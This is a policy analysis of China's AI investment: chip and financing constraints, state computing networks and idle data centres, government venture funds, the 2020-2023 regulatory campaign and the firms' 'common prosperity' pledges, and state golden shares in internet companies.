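Wright told the New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than the shortage of chips. The figures for start-ups are the best support for this view. Private investment in Chinese AI came to $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index, though the index probably misses much of the money from state funds. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, also treats money as the start-ups' main disadvantage, noting that they are months behind the leading US laboratories with a tenth of the funds. But this can also support the opposite conclusion, since companies that come so close with a tenth of the money cannot have suffered too badly from the lack of it.

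The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that wants to keep export controls, sees chips as the tighter limit. It calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than Chinese factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. At the $20,000 apiece that ByteDance was expected to pay, those chips would cost $60 billion, or 43% of Rhodium's capex total for the year. Servers and buildings would add to the cost, but Chinese companies could probably have raised the money if both governments had let them buy the chips.

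Domestic factories cannot make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The first obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. Huawei plans to address this by stacking circuits vertically, but the technique will not appear in an Ascend chip until 2030.

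The big firms' behaviour also suggests that a shortage of chips limits their spending more than a shortage of money. Tencent's quarterly capex fell through the first three quarters of 2025 while it had plenty of cash. Its managers blamed the supply of accelerators, and Rhodium accepts that explanation. In November 2026 Alibaba warned of a smaller build-out because of a US rule on access to chips, although it had $73 billion in reserve and customers waiting for capacity.

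DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now," according to a leaked transcript that Stan's article quotes from the New York Times. DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion, a large sum for a start-up, and a founder speaking to investors has a reason to stress his need for money. Liang also said that DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300, so part of the expense is the cost of working around the chip shortage.

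For the four large firms, chips are the tighter limit at the end of 2026, while smaller developers face both limits. An order from Beijing to spend more would mostly push up the price of scarce hardware. Officials could change who uses the existing machines much more easily than they could add more. Wright may still be right later in the decade. If T-Head and Huawei deliver large volumes of chips in 2027 and 2028, Chinese firms will have to pay for them after two more years of heavy spending.

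## Earlier attempts to organise AI: the "national team" and the national computing network

Since 2017 the Chinese state has made two large attempts to organise AI. It assigned fields of AI to chosen companies, and it planned a national network of data centres, including where they should be built. Alibaba and Tencent took part in both. Neither attempt visibly changed how much they spent, though the second probably had some influence on where they built data centres.

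### Fifteen companies and their fields

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to put China at the forefront of AI by 2030. That November, 15 ministries set up four "national open innovation platforms", each run by one company in one field. The press called the companies the "national team". The science ministry added a fifth company in 2018 and ten more in 2019.

| Year | Companies and assigned fields |
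|---|---|
| 2017 | Alibaba Cloud (city management), Baidu (self-driving vehicles), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (speech) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (computer vision) |
| 2019 | Huawei (basic software and hardware), Hikvision (video perception), Megvii (visual perception), Yitu (visual computing), JD.com (supply chains), Ping An (financial inclusion), Xiaomi (home automation), Qihoo 360 (security), TAL Education (education), Mininglamp (marketing) |

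Cheng and Lim compiled this list from company and government documents. As of December 2024 it had no entry later than 2019, and ByteDance was not on it.

Designation gave a company the leading role in its field. Cheng and Lim also mention state investment, help with regulation and partnerships. In return, the ministry expected each company to open its tools to smaller firms and developers in the same field. Cheng and Lim give no sums for the support and did not set out to measure results.

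The state held no shares in ten of the team's 15 companies, and its average stake was about 6%. Its stake in iFlytek, held through the telecoms operator China Mobile, comes from a deal signed years before iFlytek joined the team. That deal gave China Mobile a seat on a board committee that advises on large investments and research priorities. This is a more definite say over spending than anything the state is known to have gained by naming companies to the team.

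There seems to be no public evidence that any of the first four companies changed its spending because of its title. The ministries appear to have picked companies that were each already strong in the assigned field, which is at most mild steering. Alibaba had started its City Brain traffic system in Hangzhou in 2016. Baidu had opened its Apollo self-driving software to other companies in April 2017, and Tencent had launched a medical imaging product that August. iFlytek had specialised in speech since 1999.

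Baidu's platform grew into a robotaxi business, Apollo Go. TAL Education lost much of its business two years after joining the national team, when the state banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. According to MERICS, the US government put iFlytek and SenseTime on its Entity List in 2019 and added Qihoo 360 in 2020. The list restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company.

The 15 fields did not include general-purpose language models, the technology behind most of the growth in spending since 2023. When ChatGPT set off a race to build them, officials did not divide the work among companies. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, according to Wang in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a significant waste of resources, especially computing power.

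Membership of the team was a poor predictor of success in that race. On a Chinese-language benchmark from March 2025 that MERICS cites, DeepSeek scored 70, Alibaba 66 and ByteDance 65, while iFlytek scored 41 and SenseTime 32. If Beijing had concentrated its resources on the companies it chose between 2017 and 2019, it would have missed ByteDance, now probably the largest spender, and DeepSeek, which did not yet exist.

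### How the computing network should work

Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme was meant to take advantage of those lower prices. Work that can tolerate a delay, such as storing records or training models, would go west, while services that need an instant response would stay near their users. According to *绿色算力赋能Token出海的挑战与路径* (魏 and 金, 2026), officials laid out the programme in 2021 and launched it fully in 2022, with many of the new data centres in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou.

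The programme has eight hubs, which a national computing network is supposed to connect to one another and to data centres elsewhere. Cities and companies had built separately and to different standards, creating what the newspaper article *织就算力一张网* (2026) calls "islands" of computing power. A company in Shanghai could use the network to send a job to a scheduling system, which would find a suitable centre with spare capacity and return the result. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, links the idea to US export controls, since a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips has more reason to keep its existing ones busy.

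Many of the physical links exist. By mid-2026, more than 70 transmission routes connected hubs and major regions, and officials had approved 17 regional connection points, according to Xinhua. Data takes about 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs, 环球网 reports. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, counts 578 pools of computing resources on the network, but adds that delays from some regions to Shanghai reach 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for uses such as advanced self-driving.

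The network is better at sending separate jobs to different centres, such as a weather forecast to one and a drug simulation to another, than at training a single frontier model. A national AGI effort would probably need to train such a model. Chips that train a single model exchange results constantly, so they work best close together on very fast links. Jobs spread over different makes of chip also lose much of their efficiency, as 郭 explains.

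An executive at the server maker Sugon, which has an interest in the project, said that scheduling work across centres had raised use of the network from below 50% to full load. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, was more cautious, telling China Securities Journal in June 2026 that matching different kinds of work to suitable machines was a very complex problem and stressing the need to make good use of one's own computing power. Alibaba and the telecoms operators already schedule jobs across their own data centres without needing the national network, and there is little sign that they have handed their best machines over to it.

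### Who paid and who moved west

Local governments paid for a good part of the construction of computing centres. They and the companies they own to finance infrastructure made up about 35% of investors in the centres, according to the economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors (2026). In December 2024 the State Council allowed local governments to use special-purpose bonds as equity in computing projects. According to 郭, the three state-owned telecoms companies have 28% of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent 25%, and independent computing suppliers 22%, which leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments.

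Hub cities also offer subsidies, but these are tiny compared with the big firms' budgets. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year, including 50 million yuan for computing vouchers (廉, 2026). Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 averaged more than four times that annual sum per day.

Private companies contributed mainly by building or renting data centres in the hubs for their own use. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) describes ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and others gathering in a few cities. The most successful is Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap electricity and a helpful local government and is fairly close to Beijing. Its data centres total about 12.5 gigawatts including planned sites, while those online in 2025 totalled 1.2 gigawatts.

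Ulanqab is the best evidence that the programme influenced private spending. Officials made some places more attractive, and companies that needed a lot of electricity had good commercial reasons to go there. The same companies kept building in Malaysia and Thailand, where they could use better chips. Many local governments elsewhere in China also tried to attract data centres, whether or not the national plan favoured their areas. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports a nationwide scramble in which some major cities lost new investments to towns and counties.

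In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($299 billion) plan for a nationwide network of data centres with at least 80% domestic chips. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as a projection of the total investment their data infrastructure guidelines would bring about. The sum is therefore at least partly a forecast of what others will spend rather than a central budget. It averages about $60 billion a year, roughly half of what Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu will probably spend in 2026.

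### How much computing power stands idle

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use in June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Sheng and his co-authors put the number in operation at about 150 in late 2024. If both counts use the same definition, the number more than tripled in about a year and a half.

Estimates of how many of these machines stand idle vary partly because they measure different things. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) lists five common measures: whether the racks hold equipment, whether the machines are switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work goes into training a model, and whether anyone is paying. A data centre full of servers but without customers would count as fully used on the first measure and unused on the last.

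| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Racks filled with equipment, all data centres, June 2026 | 71.4% |
| Accelerator hours used, as a share of hours available, 2025 | 36.8% |
| Average use of AI centres' computing power, Inspur estimate | about 30% |
| Newly built computing resources in use, mid-2025 | possibly as little as 20% |

The 36.8% comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. It calculated that AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion accelerator hours in 2025 and that users took up 1.4 billion. The lowest figure, which MERICS cites, is an upper estimate of waste. A similar claim, that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle, circulated after JPMorgan repeated it in a report. 观察者网 objects that this claim mixes ordinary data centres with AI centres, but agrees that many local AI centres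 are underused.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu has told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers are idle. This is hard to reconcile with the national average. If the cloud companies, which have a quarter of the market, had used all their capacity in 2025, the other operators would have used only about 16% of theirs on average. Either the claims of full use are overstated, or the national count misses much of the cloud companies' capacity.

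The exact numbers are uncertain, but use clearly varies between centres. 郭 found that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at close to full load, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Among centres with around a thousand accelerators, the best reach 60 to 85% use, but most of those that are state-owned or in western China reach only 25 to 45%. Sheng and his co-authors describe a centre in a western city that cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.5 million) a year to run but had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30% of its computing power.

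Location makes this worse, because the west has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only about 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. As more computing goes into answering users instead of training models, response time matters more, and data centres far from users become harder to fill.

Local officials had reasons to build anyway. According to 虎嗅网, their superiors judged them by investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing power, whereas a company cares about the computing hours it can sell and the cost of each answer. Wang found that localities proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many outside the west, and later scrapped more than 100.

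### The party newspaper's warning

On 25 November 2026 Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, warned against everyone rushing to build computing capacity at once. It wrote that many places had bought chips to secure an "entry ticket" to the industry without considering who would use them, and that local state companies had often chosen low-end and mid-range chips that could not keep up with newer models. If the computing centres failed to find customers, it warned, the costs could burden local state investors with debt and even create financial risks.

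The foreign technology site Radar Digital, in *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), reported the warning alongside the forecast growth in Chinese AI spending. Study Times held up the big internet companies as the successful example, rather than accusing them of overbuilding, because they had secured advanced chips and kept them fully loaded with training and applications. It wanted the market to play the decisive role in allocating resources, with better planning by the government. This position offers little support for officials taking over the companies' computing budgets.

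Other official outlets had raised the problem earlier. In June, Banyuetan, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the party's propaganda department, ran an article on shortages coexisting with idle capacity. The weekly Liaowang criticised local governments for competing to attract AI companies with ever larger computing subsidies. Wang reports that the planning ministry has told localities to avoid duplicate investment and has tightened approvals for new data centres. An editorial in Yicai, published the day after the Study Times article, mainly blamed local incentives. It said officials had treated computing centres like property that would earn a steady rent, although chips and demand were changing too fast for that.

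Sheng and his co-authors propose a first warning for places where use falls below 40% and a more serious one below 30%, with new approvals suspended under either. The national average for 2025 would have triggered the first warning.

Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) makes a case for accepting the waste. It argues that an exuberant stock market funds AI infrastructure in the United States, and that China, which lacks such a market, has to use state-backed finance instead. On this view, some redundant projects would be acceptable if they helped China avoid stagnation. The argument is more convincing for buildings and power lines, which will still be useful in ten years, than for accelerators. Sheng and his co-authors put the useful life of AI infrastructure at three to five years, so a centre that waits that long for customers may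 have little useful computing capacity left to sell.

Idle centres are also a poor reserve for a national AGI effort. Most are small, many contain chips that developers avoid, and they lack the engineers and software needed to run a large cluster. To train a leading model soon, the state would need machines that are already in use, and the private firms operate many of the best ones.

### Chip funds and government venture capital

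State investment has favoured the suppliers of these machines. The three phases of the national chip fund raised more than eleven times as much as the national AI fund. The first phase backed companies such as the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment supplier NAURA. Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024) found in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* that local governments and companies provided 64% of the second phase but only 36% of the third, and that large national banks made up the difference.

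The industry and finance ministries launched the AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. It invests in young companies, from suppliers of computing power and data to makers of robots and self-driving vehicles. A 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) national venture capital fund followed less than a year later, with AI as one of several priorities.

Both are government guidance funds, which use state money to draw other investors into favoured industries. By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.15 trillion) to such funds, according to Wang, though they had not necessarily paid it in. The central government seldom picks the companies itself. The 2025 venture fund, for instance, puts money into regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private managers. Local officials often require a company to invest in their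 area in return. These officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so money meant to be invested for 15 or 20 years often comes with much shorter deadlines.

The most detailed evidence on the effects of this money comes from a 2024 working paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, summarises it. The economists combined three databases covering 2000 to 2023. Because government funds often invest in other funds, the economists traced the money through 1,863 government funds and 6,514 intermediate ones until they could link more than 90% of it to specific companies. They then compared the government investments with 331,302 private venture investments.

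Government funds invested $912 billion over about a decade. About $210 billion of that (23%), or $21 billion a year, went to AI-related companies. The brief gives the number of these companies as both 1.4 million and over 9,000, probably because it uses two definitions of an AI company. The average investment would be about $150,000 under the first definition and $23 million under the second. Even $23 million would buy only a small cluster of advanced accelerators.

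The government funds were more active in poorer regions than private investors, and they backed companies that had produced less software. By 2023 these companies' software output had grown by 500%, faster than that of privately funded companies, but it had started from a lower base and was still smaller in total. Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the AI companies, and the government invested first in 71% of them. The economists interpret the government's investment as a signal that encouraged private investors to follow. The order alone does not prove this, because officials may have found promising local companies earlier. The brief does not settle whether the results justified the cost.

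The study covers young companies and ends in 2023, so it has little bearing on the budgets of Alibaba or Tencent, but it helps explain why state money is unlikely to fund an expensive and uncertain bet on AGI. State investors provided 78% of the capital in Chinese equity funds in 2023, and Boullenois and colleagues found them very averse to losses, which can look like corruption. Many treat a shareholding almost as a loan and expect their principal back. Wang notes that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a clause that can force a company to buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target.

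Rhodium's forecast that state-led investment will stay with chips, not frontier laboratories, fits this record. In January 2026 the state-backed investment bank CICC found that Chinese AI investment had focused on underlying technologies such as advanced semiconductors because the country could not buy enough foreign chips, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). State investors have nonetheless led some of the largest funding rounds for AI start-ups. But a laboratory can often raise private money or belong to a profitable internet company, while a chip factory needs billions of dollars years before it sells anything. If the factories succeed, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu will benefit as customers, but they will still pay for the chips themselves.

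## The regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2023 and the firms' "common prosperity" pledges

State funds have put little money into the large internet companies. But in 2021, during a regulatory campaign against their industry, Tencent and Alibaba each pledged about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) of their own money to social programmes in support of goals the party had set. Tencent had spent about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to its accounts. Alibaba does not appear to have published a total for its spending.

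### How officials applied pressure

The campaign began with Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 3 November, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the Shanghai exchange suspended a listing that would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record at the time. Officials had just published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant funded only a small part of its loans itself, so it would have needed far more capital under the rules.

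In April 2021 the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for stopping its merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba had to end the practice and undergo three years of supervised "rectification". KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that the regulator declared the process over on 30 August 2024.

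Officials acted against the ride-hailing company Didi on data security grounds. Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York at the end of June 2021, reportedly against the advice of the Cyberspace Administration. Within days the agency opened a review, barred Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its main app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and could not resume registering users until January 2023.

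Officials regulated games through product rules and licences. In August 2021 the publications regulator limited under-18s to three hours of online play in a normal week, and it approved no new games for more than eight months. Tencent complied quickly. Its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2021* reports that minors spent 88% less time and 73% less money on its Chinese games in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. Minors still accounted for 1.5% of receipts from these games, so the limits cost Tencent roughly 4% of what the games would otherwise have taken in.

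| Company | Instrument | Largest fine (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Listing approval, lending rules | 7.1 (July 2023) |
| Alibaba | Antitrust law | 18.2 (April 2021) |
| Didi | Data-security review | 8.0 (July 2022) |
| Meituan (food delivery) | Antitrust law | 3.4 (October 2021) |
| Tencent's payment unit | Financial regulation | 3.0 (July 2023) |

These five fines came to about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion), which went to the treasury. Regulators used only vetoes and penalties, though some of the vetoes were severe enough to threaten a business. No regulator told the companies to invest a given amount in anything. State investors also acquired golden shares in some of the companies' subsidiaries during these years.

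The campaign wound down during 2023. In January a senior central bank official said that the overhaul of financial businesses at 14 internet companies was largely complete, and Ma gave up control of Ant. The fines on Ant and Tencent's payment unit in July closed the main remaining cases. That month the party and the cabinet published 31 measures to support private business. Officials had also become more sensitive to investors. In December a draft rule to limit spending in games cut Tencent's share price by 12% in a day, and the regulator removed the draft from its website the next month.

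### What Tencent and Alibaba promised

"Common prosperity" is Xi's term for a fairer distribution of income and wealth. Tencent made its pledge in two parts. The first, 50 billion yuan in April 2021, came nine days after Alibaba's fine. China Daily (2021) reports that it was for basic science, education, carbon neutrality, food, energy and water supplies, and technology for the elderly. Tencent announced another 50 billion yuan in August, one day after Xi made common prosperity a key national goal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent earmarks US$7.7 billion for 'common prosperity' to answer Xi Jinping's call*. This second sum was for low-income households, rural areas, basic health care and schools.

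Alibaba followed on 2 September with a pledge of 100 billion yuan by 2025. China Daily's *Alibaba invests 100b yuan to promote common prosperity* (2021) lists technological innovation, economic development, employment and care for vulnerable groups among the purposes. It also describes a 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) common prosperity fund meant to reduce inequality in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province.

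No published order required these pledges, but their timing makes it hard to see them as ordinary philanthropy. Taipei Times (2021) described technology companies as under pressure to pay for the party's political initiatives. *Alibaba CEO defends company’s $15.5 billion donation to China’s ‘common prosperity’ drive* (Gordon, 2021) noted that other technology groups also promised billions, which showed support for Xi and improved their image during the crackdown.

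Bloomberg searched more than 4,000 stock exchange filings from the second half of August 2021 and found that at least 73 listed companies had used the "common prosperity" slogan, 林 reports. That was less than 2% of the filings, but the companies included Meituan, Bank of China and the insurer Ping An.

Both companies kept most of the money under their own management. Tencent set up an internal Sustainable Social Value organisation. Alibaba planned its own permanent body to run the programme, according to Zhang (2021), in *Alibaba to invest RMB 100 billion to help common prosperity*. Provincial officials may have had a say over the Zhejiang fund, whose terms are unclear. The party had chosen the theme, but the companies could still choose most of the projects and when to pay for them.

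### How much they spent

Tencent's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its earlier accounts give the following figures for its social programmes and capex.

| Year | Social programmes (billion yuan) | Capex (billion yuan) | Social spending relative to capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.7 | 33.4 | 2% |
| 2022 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 32% |
| 2023 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 16% |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 76.8 | 3% |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 79.2 | 3% |
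| Total | 15.4 | 231.3 | 7% |

After five years, Tencent had recorded about 15% of the sum it pledged for its social programmes. At its 2025 pace, the rest would take another 33 years. In 2024, it spent about as much on share buybacks as it had pledged in total.

Tencent did not break its promise, because it had set no firm deadline and had called the commitment long-term. The accounts may also understate its spending. The line covers "mainly" donations and expenses, so it could leave out buildings, equipment or stakes in companies that Tencent counts towards the pledge. Some commitments, such as a ten-year, 10 billion yuan programme of research grants that Tencent announced in 2022, take years to pay out. But even if Tencent had spent twice the recorded total, that would be less than a third of the pledge.

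Tencent's social spending was highest in 2022, when the campaign was still under way, and had fallen by more than half by 2024. This pattern would fit a company that paid according to the pressure it felt, but a burst of start-up donations in 2022 would also produce it, so the figures are at most weak evidence that pressure drove the spending. The amount rose again to 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, from 0.9 billion a year earlier, though Tencent now includes other donations in this figure.

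Alibaba's pledge did have a deadline, but it is much harder to check. Spending 100 billion yuan evenly between September 2021 and the end of 2025 would have meant about 23 billion a year. Donations of that size would have equaled about a third of Alibaba's net income in the year to March 2023, and investors would surely have noticed them. Either Alibaba spent much less, or a large part of the money was investment in its own business.

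The terms easily allowed for the second possibility. The plans 林 lists include a fund for the technology industry, digital infrastructure in poorer regions, support for small businesses and the modernisation of farming. Alibaba sells cloud services, and small merchants and farmers sell through its sites, so it could have made many of these investments anyway. Only the Zhejiang fund, a fifth of the pledge, had the declared purpose of reducing inequality. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining 80 billion yuan was new spending.

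Relabelling is a smaller problem in Tencent's figures, because they consist mainly of donations and expenses. Tencent has some incentive to classify costs as social, since it excludes such costs from adjusted profit. But this doesn't matter much, because the social programmes cost only about 1% of adjusted profit in 2025.

### What the campaign cost

The most common measure of the damage is the fall in share prices. A column republished by DP Tribune put the losses of Chinese companies listed abroad at more than $1 trillion, without separating the effect of regulation from other causes. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. For part of that time, technology shares were falling worldwide and Chinese cities were under lockdown, so the campaign caused only some of the decline.

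Price movements on particular days are better evidence. Alibaba's shares fell about 8% in New York on the day the exchange halted Ant's listing. They rose more than 6% in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the 18.2 billion yuan fine. Investors apparently feared an open-ended investigation more than the fine, which Alibaba could easily afford.

Tencent's capital spending fell by 46% in 2022, from 33.4 billion yuan ($5.0 billion) to 18.0 billion. In its 2021 results, the company had said it would stop pursuing cloud revenue "at all costs", citing changes in the market. It also blamed the slump in its advertising revenue partly on new rules for education, property and insurance companies, which had been large advertisers. The campaign reduced the income Tencent had to invest, but so did the weak economy, and its accounts don't show how much each contributed.

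*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, is the best study of the effect on investment. It covers start-ups in 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022, and treats the antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, which took effect on 7 February 2021, as the start of the new regime. Using a difference-in-differences method, it compares how much 41 industries in which companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Didi had already been very active changed after the guidelines with how much the other 127 changed. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out.

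The number of investments per month fell by 22.66% in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. Founders who started companies in these industries were less likely to copy the platforms' business models. Because the money does not seem to have simply moved abroad, Rong and colleagues conclude that investors became more cautious about the rules.

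This is fairly strong evidence that the campaign discouraged start-ups, with two reservations. After February 2021 the exposed industries also faced the data rules, the limits on games and the ban on for-profit tutoring, so the estimate probably captures the effect of the whole campaign and not just the antitrust guidelines. And if investors moved money from the exposed industries to the comparison group, the relative decline would overstate the loss to the economy. The party might even have welcomed a shift from food delivery to chips. KrASIA describes state-backed investment in a maker of automotive semiconductors and in a company that designs proteins with AI, as well as large sums for university laboratories.

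The Diplomat (2024) cites industry ministry data showing that the number of new technology start-ups fell by more than 20% between 2022 and 2023, and argues that a lack of venture capital endangers China's technology ambitions. The figure shows that start-ups did not recover quickly, but it is weak evidence of the reason because it has no comparison group and the campaign was ending by then.

### Stopping firms and directing them

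Some observers see the campaign as proof that the party can command these companies. Officials halted what would have been the largest share sale in history at two days' notice, and the country's best-known entrepreneur largely disappeared from public view for about three months. Alibaba accepted its fine without an appeal, and Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan a day after Xi's call. A company that had seen this would be unlikely to refuse if the leadership directly asked it to support a national AI project.

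The party could stop a listing or an app overnight because it only had to withhold permission. Getting 200 billion yuan of useful social spending out of two companies would have required someone to choose projects, set annual targets and check whether the companies would have spent the money anyway. There is no public sign that anyone did this after the pledges were announced. The 2021 pledges therefore show that the party can obtain promises of money under pressure, but they are poor evidence that it can direct a company's budget.

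A similar pledge for AI would be easier to keep and harder to verify. Alibaba and Tencent already spend far more on AI than they promised for common prosperity. If Beijing asked each to pledge 100 billion yuan towards artificial general intelligence, they could count servers they had already planned to buy towards the total. To change what the companies do, officials would have to specify which models to train and which customers to turn away.

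The opposite reading is that commanding companies destroys the investment the party wants. The start-up study supports this view for consumer internet industries but does not examine AI separately. Large companies' spending recovered faster than this view would predict. Tencent's capex more than tripled in 2024, within about a year of the campaign's end, once AI gave it a reason to buy servers. Still, the campaign left Tencent with a very small investment budget in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. The campaign may therefore have caused some of China's delay in building AI computing capacity, although US chip controls began at almost the same time.

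The damage also depended on the kind of order. A predictable fine did little harm to Alibaba, while uncertainty about what regulators would do next discouraged people from starting companies. If the party ordered a clearly limited AI project and compensated the firms, it might reduce investment less than the 2021 campaign did. A series of unexplained demands could reduce investment more, because AI data centres require larger commitments than most internet start-ups, and firms must make them years in advance.

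### The 2025 meeting and the private economy law

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Xi told them that the party's basic policy towards private business would not change, and called for an end to arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and levies. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% when its chief executive, Robin Li, did not appear in footage of the meeting.

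Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan investment plan a week later. The meeting may have made its managers more confident that they could spend so much without attracting hostile attention. If so, officials encouraged the investment by removing a threat rather than by giving an order. But Xi still used the old slogan, asking entrepreneurs who had become rich to help bring about common prosperity.

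The legislature's standing committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first basic law on the private sector, on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. The law promises private companies equal treatment with other firms and access to any industry that the state has not expressly restricted. It limits officials' power to freeze assets and bars police from treating commercial disputes as crimes. It also forbids officials to impose fees or fines without a legal basis, or to make companies contribute money or goods. On its face, this rule would prohibit an order to pay into a national AGI fund.

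The law also invites capable private companies to lead major national technology projects and gives them access to state research facilities. The state could use these provisions to recruit Alibaba or Tencent, with their consent, for an AI programme. The law makes charitable giving voluntary but allows officials to encourage it. A pledge like those of 2021 would probably be lawful, because the companies formally offered the money themselves.

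In a serious contest over AI, the law would do little to bind the party leadership. It makes party leadership a governing principle and requires private businesses to support it. The law also lets the state requisition property under other laws if the state pays fair compensation, so the powers in the mobilisation law remain. The same legislature can amend the law at any time. A company may sue a government agency in an administrative court, but not a party body such as the Central Science and Technology Commission, and the courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in national defence. Window guidance usually leaves no document to challenge.

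The protection is more useful against local governments, which have often raised money by fining companies or seizing their assets. A city that demanded servers from Alibaba for its computing centre would be breaking a law that the national leadership has promoted heavily. Alibaba could complain to Beijing with some hope of success, though it would have nobody to complain to if the demand came from Xi.

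The large internet companies' need to raise money from investors may restrain the leadership more than the law does. In 2021 they could pay for their investments out of profits, so a falling share price did not directly limit their spending. By 2026 their AI spending had outgrown their cash flow, and Alibaba was selling new shares to help pay for it. If Alibaba's share price fell by 80% again, it would have to sell five times as many shares to raise the same amount.

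## State shareholdings inside the firms and the forced unwinding of the Manus sale

In April 2021, three state investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for 2 million yuan ($300,000), which put an official on the private company's board. Five years later, China's planning ministry ordered the US company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that it had bought for more than $2 billion. The order showed that officials could undo a foreign sale even after the start-up had moved to Singapore. Neither form of control has visibly changed how much Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu spend on data centres.

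### The 1% stakes

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each have a domestic subsidiary with a golden share, a small state stake that can carry special rights. The table also includes Weibo, a social network whose annual report describes its state shareholder's rights.

| Group | Subsidiary | State holder | Date | Board seat | Reported rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Weimeng | WangTouTongDa | April 2020 | One of three | Veto over some content matters and some financings |
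| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology (now Douyin Information Service) | WangTouZhongWen | April 2021 | One of three | Say over strategy, investment plans, profits and top managers; control over content |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | WangTouSuiCheng | December 2022 or January 2023 | One director | Unclear |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | Wangtou Zhicheng | October 2023 | None reported | None reported |

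The Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund, which is behind all four holders. The fund shares the ByteDance stake with the state broadcaster and the Beijing city government's investment arm, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). These deals can stay out of public view for a long time. ByteDance agreed to the stake in late 2019, a year and a half before the company register showed it, according to Ye in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show*.

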